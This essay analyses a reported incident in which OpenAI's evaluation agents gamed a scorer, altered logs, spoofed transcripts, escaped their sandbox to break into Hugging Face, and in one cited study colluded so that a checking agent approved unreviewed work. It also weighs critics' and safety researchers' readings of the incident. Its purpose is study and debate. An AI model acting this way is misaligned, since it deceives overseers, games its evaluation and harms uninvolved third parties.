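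Gebru also made a political argument in a 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, which the news site Truthout republished as *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. The journalist Nermeen Shaikh introduced it by explaining that Donald Trump and the heads of several AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards on 29 September. Gebru says that executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that existing laws won't hold them liable. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

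The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* makes a similar complaint, borrowing the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that lets everyone pass on the blame until no one is held responsible. The essay argues that discussing what a machine might decide draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do.

This is a serious objection to how companies talk about the incident, and OpenAI could benefit if people remember a swarm of rogue agents and forget the missed warnings. But Gebru's description of the systems as faulty and unreliable needs qualifying. The agents were unreliable at doing what OpenAI wanted but quite effective at breaking into another company, and that effectiveness needs explaining.

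Bender and Inie's advice on language has the same difficulty. They suggest asking what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", and asking who is using it and to do what. In July, the answer would have been that OpenAI was using its models to measure how well they could hack. That answer is true, but it leaves out the break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody was using the models to attack the company.

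### Agentic risk

Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the incident is close to what safety researchers have feared. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes her as writing that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worries that future groups of agents could hide their tracks better and that companies could paper over the problem. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last, and stressed that she was speaking for herself, not for METR or her fellow investigators.

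The 50% figure is based on a feeling, and it isn't clear what the other half would consist of. Cotra had also warned of a loss of human control in 2022, so she was not a neutral reader. Her view still deserves some weight because she was one of the few outsiders who examined the agents' behaviour on site.

Academics outside the safety field were worried for different reasons. At a Stanford discussion reported by Infobae, the computer scientist Diyi Yang said researchers already knew that models took shortcuts, but the scale was new. Surya Ganguli, a physicist, thought that many models working together might develop properties that no single chatbot has, and that there is hardly any science of such groups. The political scientist Rob Reich found the deliberate deception most disturbing.

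Yang also described an unpublished study of hers in which one agent did a job and a second was supposed to check it. The two colluded, and the second approved work it had not reviewed. If the result holds up, it is a serious problem for plans to supervise agents with other agents.

OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop, though holders of the two readings often write as if one must be false. Better isolation would have left the agents no way to reach Hugging Face, and the weak isolation would probably have gone unnoticed if the agents had kept to the task. Both failures were necessary for the break-in, which is common in accidents and doesn't excuse anyone.

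The readings lead to different remedies. Someone who sees only negligence will fix the sandbox and fine the company, while someone who sees agentic risk will also want to know why the models behaved this way, because a more capable model might get out of the improved sandbox.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended tight permissions and careful monitoring, and the incident is a good argument for that advice because OpenAI failed at both. The break-in also exposed the problem before OpenAI had released the main model involved. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected early tests to reveal such problems with little harm, and this test harmed a company that had no part in it. The break-in also came after two months of warnings, which by their prediction should have led to a redesign.

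### What the agents were pursuing

The experiments on verse had found a plan that lasted for one line. Whatever guided the agents in July lasted for days, continued despite the barriers between them, and led to actions as different as posting messages, altering records and breaking into a company. This is goal-directed behaviour by Chan and colleagues' definition, since the agents acted as if somebody had designed them to achieve a measurable objective. One could predict fairly well what the 700 agents would do next by assuming they were trying to get the scorer to accept cheated results, while an entirely correct description of how each model chose its next token could be useless for that purpose.

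The agents' messages also differ as evidence from LaMDA's lines about its fear of being turned off, which led to no action by LaMDA. In February, Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, had mocked the idea that AI agents were plotting our downfall on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Scepticism was reasonable there, because a post about plotting doesn't show that an agent will act on it. On the July message board, agents passed on techniques that other agents then used, so the messages worked whether or not the agents meant anything by them.

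The cultural-technology view, which treats language models as a technology for passing knowledge between people, can explain part of this. People have written a great deal about hacking and cheating in tests, and the models had presumably learned from it. But during that week, copies of the software passed knowledge to each other while no one at OpenAI intervened.

A defender of the tool view can say that the aim was still a human one, because OpenAI chose the test and people built the scorer. The aim did begin with people, but OpenAI wanted to find out how well its models could hack, and the agents pursued a score that would have been useless for that purpose. The definition of agentic risk concerns this gap between what people intend and what a system pursues. The attempts to alter logs also fit Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception, which doesn't require intent, if the altered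 logs would have led staff to accept a false result that benefited the agents.

Bengio and colleagues had predicted that agents would seek resources and try to preserve themselves as a means to other goals. The incident supports the first part of the prediction, since the agents gained internet access and used it, but it doesn't clearly support the second. OpenAI and METR both connect the agents' behaviour to the test, and neither claims to have found an aim beyond it, or any feeling. The Nation calls the agents "quite thrilled" by their collective powers, but concedes that they can't feel excitement.

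It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary use. OpenAI had reduced these agents' safeguards and asked them to hack, so the result is weak evidence that an agent managing a hospital's appointments would attack another company. The unsanctioned board and the altered logs are more worrying, because hacking tests don't require either. The Nation also reports that Anthropic has disclosed four break-ins by its agents and Meta one, so the cause is probably not specific to OpenAI.

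"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warns that readers may imagine a mind behind fluent text. People who infer a motive from an agent's written reasoning run the same risk as Lemoine did with LaMDA. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The agents' actions are better evidence than their writing, though in this case the agents had also tampered with some of the records of those actions.

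METR has called for longer independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that it wants them to establish whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning rewarded the misbehaviour, whether the developer's planned remedies address the cause, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could presumably change the training if only a few runs had taught the agents to cheat, but the behaviour will be much harder to fix if it appears whenever developers reward capable models for high scores. Six days at OpenAI's offices were not enough to tell which is true.
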